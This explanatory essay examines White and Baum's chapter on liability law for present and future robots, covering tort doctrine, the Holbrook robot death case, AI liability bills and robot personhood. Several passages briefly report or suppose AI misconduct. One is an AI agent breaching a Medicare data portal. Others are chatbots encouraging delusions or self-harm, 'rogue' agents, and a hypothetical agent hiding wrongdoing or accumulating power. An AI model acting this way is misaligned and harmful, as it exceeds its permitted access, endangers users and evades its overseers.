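# White and Baum on liability law for present and future robots and AI

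## The chapter and the liability rules it relies on

Liability is a legal duty to answer for a harm, usually by paying the person harmed. When a robot injures someone, that duty might fall on its manufacturer, installer, owner or operator. In *Liability Law for Present and Future Robotics Technology* (2017), Trevor N. White and Seth D. Baum examined this question for the robots of their day and for robots that nobody had yet built. They belonged to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank concerned with dangers large enough to threaten human civilization, which helps explain why their chapter also covers global disaster.

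The chapter is on pages 66 to 79 of *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a collection edited by Lin, Abney and Jenkins (2017) that Oxford University Press published in hardback on 2 November 2017. Four of the other five chapters in the book's first part are about self-driving cars. White and Baum cover manufacturing and medicine as well as transportation.

White and Baum claim that current and near-future robots pose no significant challenge for the law because existing liability rules, or minor variations of them, can handle the harms these robots cause. Robots that merit legal personhood would pose a greater challenge. A legal person is an entity, such as a human or a company, that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties, and a robot with that status could itself be liable. Robots able to cause a global catastrophe, meaning harm severe enough to threaten human civilization or survival, would also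 strain the law. White and Baum say both cases depend on whether people can build such robots.

A figure in the chapter classifies how far liability law applies according to the type of robot and the size of the harm. Separating the two is useful because a robot's legal status and the damage it does can vary independently. If a robot with a strong claim to personhood dented a parked car, a court would have trouble deciding who the defendant was but could easily set the damages. A machine with no real claim to personhood could contribute to a catastrophe, in which case the defendant would be an ordinary company that owed more than it could pay.

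### The 2015 column

White and Baum first made their case in a Guardian column, "When robots kill". The notes to Huberman (2020), *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, date it to 23 July 2015. A death at a Volkswagen plant in Baunatal, Germany, prompted the column. A robot gripped a 22-year-old contractor who was helping to set it up and crushed him against a metal plate, according to Fox Business' *Robot grabs worker, causing fatal injuries at Volkswagen plant in Germany*. A company spokesman said initial conclusions pointed to human error rather than a problem with the robot. German prosecutors were considering whether to bring charges and, if so, against whom.

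The machine was conventional, despite the headlines about killer robots. According to *Incident 24* in the AI Incident Database, an online catalogue of such accidents, the death occurred on 29 June 2015 and the robot had no link to AI. Baunatal is therefore an easy case for the view that existing law can cope, because a court could examine what each person on the site did, much as it would after a crane accident. It provides little evidence about how the law would handle machines that learn.

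Legal scholars were already studying the subject. Hubbard's *Sophisticated Robots* (2014), in the Florida Law Review, discussed how to balance liability, regulation and innovation as large, mobile robots spread.

### What liability is for

The prosecutors in Germany were dealing with criminal law, but most of the law that matters here is tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. A successful claim usually leads to a payment.

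Ordinary damages are meant to compensate the injured person by putting them, as far as money can, in the position they would have been in without the injury. An article on AI liability in the magazine Noema describes this as making the plaintiff whole. The prospect of having to pay is also a deterrent. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that fear of adverse judgments or costly settlements can push developers of frontier AI, the most capable systems, toward safer practices before anyone is hurt.

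Measures that serve one of these purposes usually serve the other, but not always. A public fund for accident victims would compensate them without giving any particular firm a reason to be careful, and a fine paid to the state would deter firms without helping the victim. Which purpose matters more depends on the harm. Compensation can meet most of a victim's needs after a broken arm, but a catastrophe may leave nobody to compensate, or no court to order compensation.

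Some theorists reject this view of tort law as a tool. Huberman works within a tradition that treats it as corrective justice, in which a particular defendant has wronged a particular plaintiff and owes that plaintiff repair. On this view, a robot maker is liable only if the injury traces back to something it did wrong, even if it is rich and could have prevented the accident cheaply. The disagreement makes little practical difference for a badly wired robot arm, because both camps would make the manufacturer pay. It begins to matter when a machine's learned behavior injures someone and no person seems to have acted wrongly. A lawmaker interested in deterrence can still pick out the party best placed to prevent the next accident, but a believer in corrective justice must first find a wrong.

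### What the injured person must prove

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, which makes a person liable for the resulting harm. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the injury. The defendant's intentions, good or bad, don't matter. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, cites a standard handbook of American tort law for the point that "conduct is everything". An engineer who skips an obvious test may therefore be negligent even if they mean well.

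The claimant must also show that a reasonable person could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, though not the exact way it came about. Huberman gives the example of a Canadian father who started a motorized toboggan by a dangerous method of his own invention. His son lost control of it, and it hit a gas pipe at a school. Gas escaped into the boiler room, where a pilot light ignited it and caused an explosion. The court held the father liable because physical damage from a runaway toboggan was foreseeable, even though nobody would have predicted that sequence of events.

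Courts do not always describe the risk so broadly. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, an English case, a cement cover fell into a cauldron of molten liquid. Burns from a splash would have been foreseeable, but the liquid instead exploded from below the surface, and the injured worker lost. Huberman contrasts the case with others like the toboggan one to show how much the outcome depends on the level of detail at which a court describes the danger. It is easy to foresee that a robot might hit someone, but harder to foresee that it might learn a particular habit and hit someone because of it, so a claim about a learning machine could succeed under the first description and fail under the second.

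Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that anyone was careless. The claimant still has to show that the defendant carried on the activity in question and that the activity caused the injury. Huberman adds that the harm must be of the kind that makes the activity so dangerous. A company that blasts rock is strictly liable if a stone flies through a neighbor's window, but a visitor who slips on its office stairs has to prove negligence.

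Blasting is a standard example of an abnormally dangerous activity because care alone cannot make it safe. In a model bill of July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, describes such activities as those that carry a high risk of grave harm that reasonable care cannot eliminate, and that are carried on by a small number of actors who profit from them. The group wants strict liability to apply to catastrophic harm from AI models too. The bill's last condition is narrower than the traditional American test, under which the fact that an activity is not in common use counts toward strict liability, whether or not anyone profits from it.

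*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, reports the usual answer to the old puzzle of why a defendant who behaved reasonably should pay at all. The answer is that some activities are reasonable, and so not negligent, but involve "extraordinary" dangers for which the defendant should pay. The article objects that if policy alone determines which dangers are extraordinary, lawmakers can subsidize a favored industry by labeling it ordinary and leaving it under the more lenient negligence rule. The objection has some force for robotics because many governments would like to attract the industry.

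Product liability is the set of rules under which makers and sellers answer for injuries caused by defective products. The claimant need not prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury, so the term "strict", which lawyers often use for this liability, is misleading. The defect may lie in one badly made unit, in the design of the whole line, or in a missing warning. A badly made unit is the simplest case because the claimant can compare it with the maker's own plans. A design can't be checked this way, and in many American states the claimant has to point to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. This requires weighing costs and benefits, which makes the argument much like one about negligence.

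According to Volkswagen's first account, nothing was wrong with the Baunatal robot. If that was right, a negligence claim against whoever made the human error would not need an argument about the robot's design, but a claim against its maker would, for instance that the machine should not have been able to start with a person within its reach.

Kingston asks whether an AI program is a product, subject to product design legislation, or a service, to which negligence applies. The answer determines what the claimant has to prove. A robot arm is plainly a product, but software that another company supplies to steer it is harder to classify. The law is more settled for simpler failures. Legal experts consulted by Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, said that responsibility for some robotic systems largely follows traditional product liability case law, with the manufacturer liable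 for a malfunctioning part. This supports White and Baum's view of present-day robots, at least where something has visibly broken.

### A worked example

Suppose that a firm sells a robot with a 1-in-100 chance, over its working life, of causing a $3 million injury, and that adding a sensor would remove the chance altogether. The expected harm is the probability multiplied by the loss:

0.01 × $3,000,000 = $30,000

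In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence that uses such figures. Omitting a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. So if the sensor costs $10,000, a firm that leaves it out is negligent and owes the injured person $3 million. If the sensor costs $50,000, leaving it out is reasonable and the injured person gets nothing, although the injury is the same. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the injury in both cases.

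The firm makes the same choice about the sensor under both rules. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $30,000 per robot in damages, so it will spend $10,000 to avoid them but not $50,000. The rules differ in who bears the remaining risk. If the firm leaves out the $50,000 sensor, the negligence rule leaves an expected loss of $30,000 per robot with the people whom the robot might injure, while strict liability shifts that loss to the firm. *Just Strict Liability* raises a concern about this kind of subsidy under negligence.

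Strict liability moves that loss onto the firm, which can affect whether it sells the robot at all. Suppose each sale earns the firm $20,000 before any damages. The firm keeps that profit under negligence, but under strict liability it loses a net $10,000 per robot on average, and it will probably stop selling unless it can raise the price or find a cheaper sensor. Whether that is a good outcome depends on how much the robot benefited everyone else.

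Although product liability has a reputation for strictness, the firm may or may not be liable under it here. If the firm fitted the sensor but one unit left the factory with a broken sensor, that unit was defective and the firm is liable, however good its inspections were. If the firm left the sensor out of the whole line, the claimant has to show that the design was defective. In a state that requires a reasonable alternative design, adding the sensor would probably qualify if it cost $10,000 but probably not if it cost $50,000.

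These calculations assume that an injured person with a good claim can prove it. In a one-page case for its bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) calls proving negligence or defect an impossible burden when the evidence about design, training and safety choices is held inside a few developers' labs. "Impossible" is an overstatement, since courts can order a defendant to hand over documents, but even partial difficulty can change what a firm decides to do. If only one in four people with a sound negligence claim could prove it, the firm's expected bill for omitting the $10,000 sensor would drop from $30,000 to $7,500, and omitting it would become the cheaper choice. Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove that the firm was careless, but still has to prove what caused the injury. The calculations also assume, under either rule, that the firm can pay the $3 million in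 damages. That is reasonable for a large manufacturer and a single injury, but a firm may be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

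## Who pays when an existing robot or AI system causes harm

After an injury, a claimant's lawyer has to find out who designed, built, installed, owned and operated the machine. The lawyer also has to establish whether the machine was defective or someone was careless, whether the harm was foreseeable, and what caused it. White and Baum argue that existing rules, or something close to them, are enough to settle these questions for present-day robots.

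For decades, courts have decided who pays when a robot causes harm. According to Mitchell (2018), in *Liability in robotics*, the first known death caused by a robot was in 1979, when an industrial arm struck Robert Williams in the head. A jury ordered the manufacturer to pay his family $10 million. Such deaths have been rare. Mitchell cites figures from the US workplace safety regulator of 30 robot deaths in 30 years, compared with about 5,000 workplace deaths of all kinds every year.

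### The Holbrook case

Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at a car parts plant in Michigan, died on 7 July 2015. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd* (2021), the assembly line where she worked had six enclosed zones, separated by walls that came partly down during production so that robots could pass parts across. To enter a zone, a worker had to press a button outside its door, wait for a green light, and then put a lock on the door to hold it open. The button stopped the robots in that zone and raised its walls, while the rest of the line kept running.

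That day a robot got stuck while reaching over a lowered wall for a misaligned trailer hitch. Holbrook had to enter the next zone to free it, and for unknown reasons she climbed over the wall instead of going around to the door. Because she didn't use the door, the zone still had power and the wall on its far side stayed down. The zone's sensors could mistake a full fixture for an empty one if the part inside shifted by four millimeters, and they apparently did so after she moved the stuck robot. Another robot then came in from the far side with a new hitch and crushed her head. Within hours the line had new programming that shut it all down whenever anyone opened a door.

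Her husband sued five companies in 2017. Courthouse News reported that the complaint named FANUC, Nachi and Lincoln Electric as makers of the robots, and said that Prodomax and Flex-N-Gate had helped to install them. Holbrook's employer was not among the five. American employees can usually collect workers' compensation without proving fault, but in exchange they can't sue their employer over an accident. Safety regulators fined the employer $7,000 for not using the lock procedure when she went in, according to Food Manufacturing's *Widower sues equipment manufacturers*. So workers' compensation law, which isn't specific to robots, kept the company best placed to make workers follow the procedure out of the lawsuit.

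Narrowing the list of defendants took four years. In 2019 the judge released one robot maker because none of its machines were involved, according to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. FANUC, which had supplied the line's robots, left the case in June 2021 by agreement between the parties. The remaining defendants were Prodomax, which had designed, built and installed the line, and the employer's affiliate Flex-N-Gate, which had hired Prodomax and bought the robots.

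Holbrook's husband then argued that the two companies had been negligent because their control program stopped one zone at a time instead of shutting down the whole line whenever a door opened. The companies replied that the program was a product. Software companies normally argue that software is not a product, because product liability can be stricter than negligence, but a 1995 Michigan statute replaces negligence claims about products with a product liability claim and caps the damages. The judge agreed with the companies, reasoning that the program was a component of the line because the robots could not have moved without it, and that stopping one zone at a time was a choice about the line's design.

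Kingston asks whether a program is a product or a service, and this answer hurt the claimant. It ended the negligence claim. It also ended the case against Flex-N-Gate, because Flex-N-Gate had neither made nor sold the line. The cap on damages would apply unless a jury found gross negligence.

Alexander and Stegmaier (2021), two lawyers writing on a blog about drug and device litigation, thought the decision was the first to treat software as a product under a state's product liability law. Other courts had mostly held that software is not a product, and Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) suggested that the case may be an outlier. The court's reasoning also depends on the program being part of a machine, in this case an assembly line, so it does not settle how the law treats a chatbot.

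Prodomax's remaining defense was that Holbrook had misused the line. In Michigan a manufacturer isn't liable for misuse it could not reasonably have foreseen. The judge found that Prodomax had foreseen this misuse, because its engineering manager testified that the walls, even when lowered, were there to stop people from passing between zones. The lowered wall stood only 37 inches above a platform beside it. Prodomax also argued that no manufacturer can guard against a user determined to bypass its safety devices. The judge said this might be true but belonged to a different defense, which Prodomax had not raised in its motion.

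The company's own safety feature was evidence that the harm was foreseeable. Foreseeability only allowed the husband's claim to proceed, and he still had to prove that the design was defective. The quick reprogramming suggests that a safer design was cheap, but federal rules of evidence generally prevent a claimant from using a later repair to prove a defect. A court may admit the repair to show that a safer design was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

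The September 2021 ruling allowed the product claims against Prodomax to proceed. Law360's timeline ends there, without a verdict or a settlement. The case gives White and Baum some support, since the judge settled each point by asking what people and companies had done, and never needed a theory of robots. It gives less support to the claim in their abstract that the law can "readily" handle such machines, because no court had ordered anyone to pay six years after a death caused by robots that did exactly what they were programmed to do.

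### The car that should have stopped

The cause of Holbrook's death was fairly clear. The cause might be much less clear in an example from the 2015 Guardian column, in which a self-driving car should have stopped fifteen feet sooner to avoid a hazard. At 30 miles per hour a car covers 44 feet per second, so a delay of about a third of a second would use up the fifteen feet. The software might have recognized the hazard too late, which would suggest a flaw in the car's design. A sensor might have left the factory faulty, or the owner might have let the brakes wear out.

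A claimant does not always have to identify the specific defect. Many American courts let a jury infer one when a product fails in a way that ordinarily happens because of a defect, provided the evidence makes other causes unlikely. This rule should be enough if a new, well-maintained car drives into a parked truck in daylight. It helps much less if a good human driver might also have hit the hazard, because the crash alone is then weak evidence that the car was defective.

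A recent trial shows how a claim can fail on either defect or cause. The family of a person killed by a truck argued that the truck should have had automatic braking for pedestrians. Daimler Truck, the manufacturer, answered that no law required such a system and that the driver and the person killed had both been negligent. It also presented tests to show that the system would not have prevented this collision. If the tests were right, the family would have lost even if the jury thought every truck should have the system. The family had planned to seek $365 million, including punitive damages, which are awarded beyond the victim's loss to punish or deter. After the judge dismissed the punitive claim, the family asked the jury for $60 million and was awarded nothing. This account comes from Daimler's lawyers, in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Shook Secures Trial Victory for Daimler Truck North America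 in Novel Case* (2026), and the verdict does not bind other juries.

A claimant may be able to sue over a human mistake instead of a fault in the software. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, video showed the safety driver looking down seconds before the impact. Mitchell reports that Uber had cut the number of safety drivers per car to one the year before. Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) lists respondeat superior, the rule that employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work, among the four most relevant forms of liability. Under this rule, a court could hold an employer liable for an inattentive safety driver without examining the car's software.

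The same kind of evidence can help the manufacturer. Five days after the Uber crash, Walter Huang died when his Tesla hit a highway median with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. Tesla blamed him for not watching the road. His family said he had complained to the dealership about Autopilot seven to ten times. If so, Tesla would have found it harder to call the failure unforeseeable, but its lawyers could also have asked why he kept using the system.

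### Machines that learn

The robots in these cases did what their makers had built or programmed them to do, or failed in familiar ways. Critics of existing law worry more about machines whose behavior nobody specified. Asaro, in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, treats liability as a central ethical issue in regulating AI and robots as they grow more autonomous. A machine that learns also poses a practical difficulty, because courts usually judge whether a product was defective by its condition when the maker sold it, and the machine may have been harmless then. Alexander and Stegmaier mostly expect trouble for software companies, but they concede that machine learning could make it much harder to establish what the defect was or who was responsible for it.

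Rachum-Twaig (2020) uses the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages in 2016 after users fed it abuse. Suppose a later Tay gained enough influence for its followers to form hate groups and injure people. Microsoft would have designed the chatbot, but users would have supplied the abuse and followers would have committed the violence. A victim would struggle to prove that the chatbot caused the attack. Foreseeability would again depend on how broadly the court described the danger. After the first Tay, any developer could foresee that a chatbot trained by the public might turn abusive, though perhaps not that its followers would form violent groups.

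In *Whose Robot Is It Anyway*, Rachum-Twaig proposes that lawmakers set some duties in advance, such as monitoring a robot after sale, building in an emergency brake and supplying software patches. A company that met these duties would face only the ordinary rules of tort. If it did not, the court would presume that it had been negligent. The claimant would only need to show that the company had failed in a duty, such as monitoring the robot, and would no longer have to reconstruct why the robot behaved as it did. White and Baum could reasonably call this a minor variation.

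Other proposals also keep much of existing liability law. *Liability for robots I*, an economic analysis, finds no general formula for liability in robot accidents and reports that proposed solutions differ between countries. Its companion paper recommends a blend of negligence and strict liability for manufacturers. In a simple version, a careless operator would pay, and the manufacturer would pay if nobody had been careless. In 2024, the British Columbia Law Institute, a Canadian law reform body, concluded that an entirely new law of torts was unnecessary.

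Courts also have older models for things that act unpredictably. A report from the US Chamber Institute for Legal Reform, part of a business lobby, suggested that judges might treat a robot like an employee, whose employer answers for its mistakes, or like a pet, as Mitchell describes. Both comparisons weaken the argument that unpredictability alone prevents the law from assigning liability, since people have long had to pay for harm their dogs cause. They work best when one person is plainly in charge, as a dog's owner usually is. A chatbot may have a developer, a business that adapts it and millions of users, and the comparison does not establish which of them should pay.

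### Harm from software alone

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

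The allegation about safety claims fits existing law quite well. It concerns what a company told its customers, so a court could decide it without settling whether software is a product or why the model produced a particular sentence. A bereaved family has a harder case. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party liable for another person's suicide, and the family would have to prove that the death would not have happened without the conversations. If the court also decided that a chatbot is not a product, the family might have to rely on negligence. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of a law review article, criticizes current American law for requiring claimants to prove negligence.

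In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and nobody can sue over a breach they have not heard about. The company is easy to identify in this case, and after this incident OpenAI could hardly call a similar breach unforeseeable. But the prime minister called the direct effects minor, even though he found the incident "completely unacceptable", and a claim for compensation is worth little when the loss is small. Ordinary liability law could probably resolve this case, but the resulting payment might be too small to change how a large AI company behaves.

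### How minor the variations are

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts say American law may not cover agents that go rogue. The policy therefore depends on something like White and Baum's claim about existing law being true of software agents as well as robots. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who will pay.

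Some of the proposals in Congress would change little. A federal draft of June 2026 would preserve existing common-law remedies, including product liability claims, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin's AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The judge in Michigan reached a similar result by interpreting an old statute, but the act could still matter a great deal to someone injured by a chatbot in a state where courts have held that software is not a product.

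Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their AI agents cause harm. It was a draft when Wu (2026) described it in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* on 7 October 2026. The bill builds on existing tort law, which already lets a bystander sue a manufacturer without having a contract with it. A separate Senate draft would go further by letting claimants sue developers for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty, while overriding state rules on AI. Nobody had formally introduced it when the law firm Barnes & Thornburg analyzed it in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

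A bill that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced by 1 October 2026 would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally as well as civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The change is hard to call minor, because criminal liability brings in prosecutors and punishment, which compensation law does not. Hawley had called for new AI regulation at a hearing the day before, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*).

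The European Union revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their national rules into line, and the directive covers products that reach the market after that date. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that its own later update introduces. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes a defect or its causal link to the injury excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that it is likely, the court must presume it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Someone hit by the car that should have stopped fifteen feet earlier would still bring a product liability claim, but the manufacturer might have to explain the delay of a third of a second.

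## When a robot could itself be held liable

Wanda Holbrook's husband sued five companies over her death but not the robots, because the law gave the robots no duties to breach and no money to pay damages. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025), every jurisdiction that had ruled on the matter by 2025 classed AI systems as objects, which have no rights or duties. When an object causes harm, courts look for a responsible person, such as its owner or manufacturer. If there is none, they treat the harm as an act of God.

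White and Baum's second challenge would come from a robot that no longer fits this scheme. They write of robots that "merit legal personhood and thus can be held liable", so in their account liability would follow from deserving personhood. Companies, by contrast, became legal persons because lawmakers found it useful to have a single entity that could own property, sign contracts and pay for its wrongs, whether or not it deserved the status.

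### Merit and convenience

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, calls these the inherent and instrumental grounds for personhood. The inherent ground depends on the machine's own nature. Chesterman would want a machine that "demonstrably experiences the world, feels obligation" and can explain why it acts as it does, and thinks no existing system comes close. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, also require consciousness. They think the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely, and that even a conscious network would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because the most advanced systems increasingly work as swarms.

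What an entity merits is a better guide to its rights than to its liability. A newborn baby is a legal person, but no court would find it negligent. Chesterman describes how an American advocacy group, the Nonhuman Rights Project, went to court to seek the release of two captive chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko. The courts accepted that the chimpanzees were intelligent but refused to release them, reasoning that rights come with duties. Critics replied that infants and people in comas are still persons even though they have no duties either. So the "thus" in White and Baum's sentence needs the further premise that the robot can carry duties as well as deserve protection.

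The instrumental case for making a robot a legal person depends on whether that status would get more victims paid or prevent more accidents, not on the robot's inner life. Lawmakers can make almost anything a legal person, and Chesterman gives temples in India and a river in New Zealand as examples. But Alexander and colleagues point out that the legal person in such cases is really an organization of humans with rights and duties concerning the river.

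### What a claim against a robot would need

Suppose a delivery robot with legal personhood knocks down a pedestrian. The pedestrian first has to identify the defendant, which is difficult because the software that caused the accident may be running in a thousand other robots, and the operator may have replaced it the next morning. A company keeps its registered name when its staff changes, and robots would need a similarly lasting identifier.

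Courts sometimes hear lawsuits against things. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the wine was nominally the defendant, though nobody thought it had done anything wrong. Alexander and colleagues explain that such cases serve only to give a court authority over property whose owner is absent or unknown.

A negligence claim would also require that the robot had a duty it could follow. Companies follow their duties through employees, who read the rules and can change what the company does. A robot would have to recognize a legal duty and adjust its own conduct. The court would need a standard of care to judge that conduct against, perhaps that of a careful human or the best robot on the market. Strict liability would avoid most of this difficulty, but a robot that owes money regardless of its conduct is little more than a source of compensation.

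Kurki, in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, argues that an AI could be liable in tort only if it could own property. In their 2015 column, White and Baum considered giving robots their own funds, and observed that this would amount to the manufacturer's own insurance. If the manufacturer pays into the fund, it is still paying for the accident, even if the account is in the robot's name. Chesterman describes a Roman forerunner of the idea, the *peculium*, which let a slave run a business without being a legal person. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo calls it a sort of "proto-limited liability company".

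Finally, liability can deter a robot only if the penalty changes what the robot does. The 2015 column also considered jailing robots. Prison deters people because they dread it, but a robot with no preferences loses nothing by being locked up. Its owner loses the use of it, so the sentence works as a fine on the owner. Some writers Chesterman cites would punish a robot by reprogramming or destroying it. Either could prevent a repeat, but neither requires a trial, as the quick reprogramming of Holbrook's assembly line showed.

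### How personhood could protect the maker

The size of the fund matters most if the robot becomes the only defendant. Take the earlier robot with a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $3 million injury, which a $10,000 sensor would prevent. Suppose the maker puts $500,000 into the robot's fund and gets back whatever is left at the end of its working life. Without the sensor, the maker expects to lose:

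0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000

The maker will therefore leave the sensor out, although it would prevent $30,000 of expected harm. If the accident happens, the victim collects $500,000 and bears the other $2.5 million. Fitting the sensor benefits the maker only when the fund exceeds $1 million.

Chesterman makes the same point about a self-driving car. If the car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. A legislature could avoid this by letting the victim sue the manufacturer as well. The car's personhood would then do no harm, but it would add little, because the victim could already sue the manufacturer without it.

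Large fleets make the problem worse. A firm with 100 of these robots could put them all in one entity holding $3 million, enough to cover one injury in full. If it instead split the same money equally among 100 entities, a victim could reach only $30,000. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI entities encourage this kind of splitting because they cost almost nothing to create. Rules that set a minimum amount of capital for each entity then become ineffective. Zucca adds that many entities may run on the same underlying model, so one defect could cause injuries across all of them at once. Even the $3 million pool could then pay for only the first injury.

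### Companies and animals

The law already deals with companies that have too little money to pay for the harm they cause. Shareholders can usually lose only what they invested, but a court can "pierce the corporate veil" and hold the people behind a company personally liable if they used it for fraud or injustice. American courts seldom do so merely because a company was short of money, so the pedestrian could not count on it.

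A company is also a poor model for a robot because people make a company's decisions, and a fine on the company reaches them through their pay, shares or jobs. A robot might have nobody inside it for a fine to hurt. Chesterman thinks the analogy fails here, because a company is a collection of humans, while an AI system is an artifact whose behavior may puzzle even its makers.

Animals are closer to robots in this respect, since they act on their own. According to Alexander and colleagues, medieval European law sometimes treated an animal or object that had caused harm as if it were responsible. Modern law holds the owner liable, in some cases without proof of carelessness. If a dog had caused the $3 million injury, a liable owner would owe the full amount and could not limit the debt by opening a small account in the dog's name. This is usually the better of the two models for a victim.

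Under the animal model, the law could also protect robots without holding them liable. Cruelty laws protect animals without making them legal persons, and Chesterman suggests that similar laws could stop people from wantonly destroying social robots.

### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the European Commission to consider a specific legal status for robots. Under this status, the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. The resolution was non-legislative, as Zevenbergen and colleagues (2018) note, so it was not binding.

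Robohub's *At what point should an intelligent machine be considered a person* describes a fuller scheme from the Parliament's underlying report. The report proposed waiting until robots became more sophisticated, when the law might reduce their creators' liability in proportion to the robots' autonomy and also require no-fault insurance. The insurance could have compensated victims well. The reduction in liability is harder to defend, because it would reward manufacturers for building machines they controlled less.

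More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter, according to the legal scholar Ryan Abbott, quoted by Heller. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission concluded that robots did not need legal personality for liability purposes, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems have no legal personality. The revised Product Liability Directive also left liability with manufacturers.

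### Whether the law needs a new status

Kovač (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, would also place AI in existing legal categories rather than create an electronic personality. Kovač is more concerned about people and companies that cannot pay for the harm their AI does, and a robot with a small fund would be another such defendant.

Commerce does not seem to require robot persons either. Chesterman notes that software already makes trades and contracts under laws such as the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which treat it as an extension of whoever uses it. Chesterman would rather make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security against possible harm. A legislature could also let an AI act for a human in limited fields such as logistics, but never in its own name. On this view, most legal systems could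 make an AI a legal person today, but no legal system has to or should.

The best current argument on the other side starts from AI agents that pursue their own goals. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts so that the law can hold them to account. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) explains the reasoning. An agent might injure someone even though no human was careless, which would leave the victim without a negligence claim. The agent would need money or computing power to pursue its goals, so a court could threaten to take them away, and that threat might work even if the agent felt nothing.

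The threat of losing resources such as computing power answers the objection that a robot has nothing to lose, provided the robot plans around its resources. The commentators concede that researchers have yet to establish whether legal incentives would influence an AI system's behavior. An agent that feared losing computing power would also have a reason to hide its wrongdoing. Chesterman warns that sanctions depend on a state that can enforce them, and a far more capable machine might evade enforcement. The argument therefore works best for machines that can understand a legal threat but can't escape it.

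One drawback is that an agent with property rights could accumulate wealth and power at human expense, although the commentators add that a sufficiently powerful one might do so without any legal status. If the only worry is that victims will go unpaid when nobody was careless, strict liability for the developer or operator would address that without giving the machine any rights.

Alexander and colleagues think much of this debate confuses two kinds of person. A fictional person, such as a company, exists because the law created it, and the law can limit its rights or dissolve it. A non-fictional person, such as a human being, exists independently of the law, which only recognizes it. They call this recognition "legal identity", and for humans it brings rights that a state cannot simply withdraw, including due process and freedom from slavery. Nothing can be both kinds of person, so a legislature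 could not give robots company-style status as a trial and upgrade them later.

White and Baum would have the law keep treating today's AI systems as objects. They tentatively favor legal identity for a small class of future systems with sufficiently human-like abilities, because they expect the law to contradict itself if it goes on treating such machines as objects. Their argument does not assume that the machines would be conscious.

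The distinction changes how a claim against a robot would work. A court could dissolve a fictional robot person as easily as a bankrupt company, but destroying a robot with legal identity would be closer to an execution. Such a robot presumably could not be property either, so it might earn wages and pay damages from them. White and Baum remark that a robot's fund is really the manufacturer's insurance. That holds for a robot that somebody owns, but it would not hold for one that earned its own money, which a robot that truly merited personhood might have a claim to do.

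### American states that have ruled it out

Four American states have barred AI personhood by law: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Utah's law forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognize legal personhood for AI, and also for bodies of water and atmospheric gases, according to AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)*. Tennessee's law excludes AI, software and "any type of machine" from the state code's definition of "person", according to the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy.

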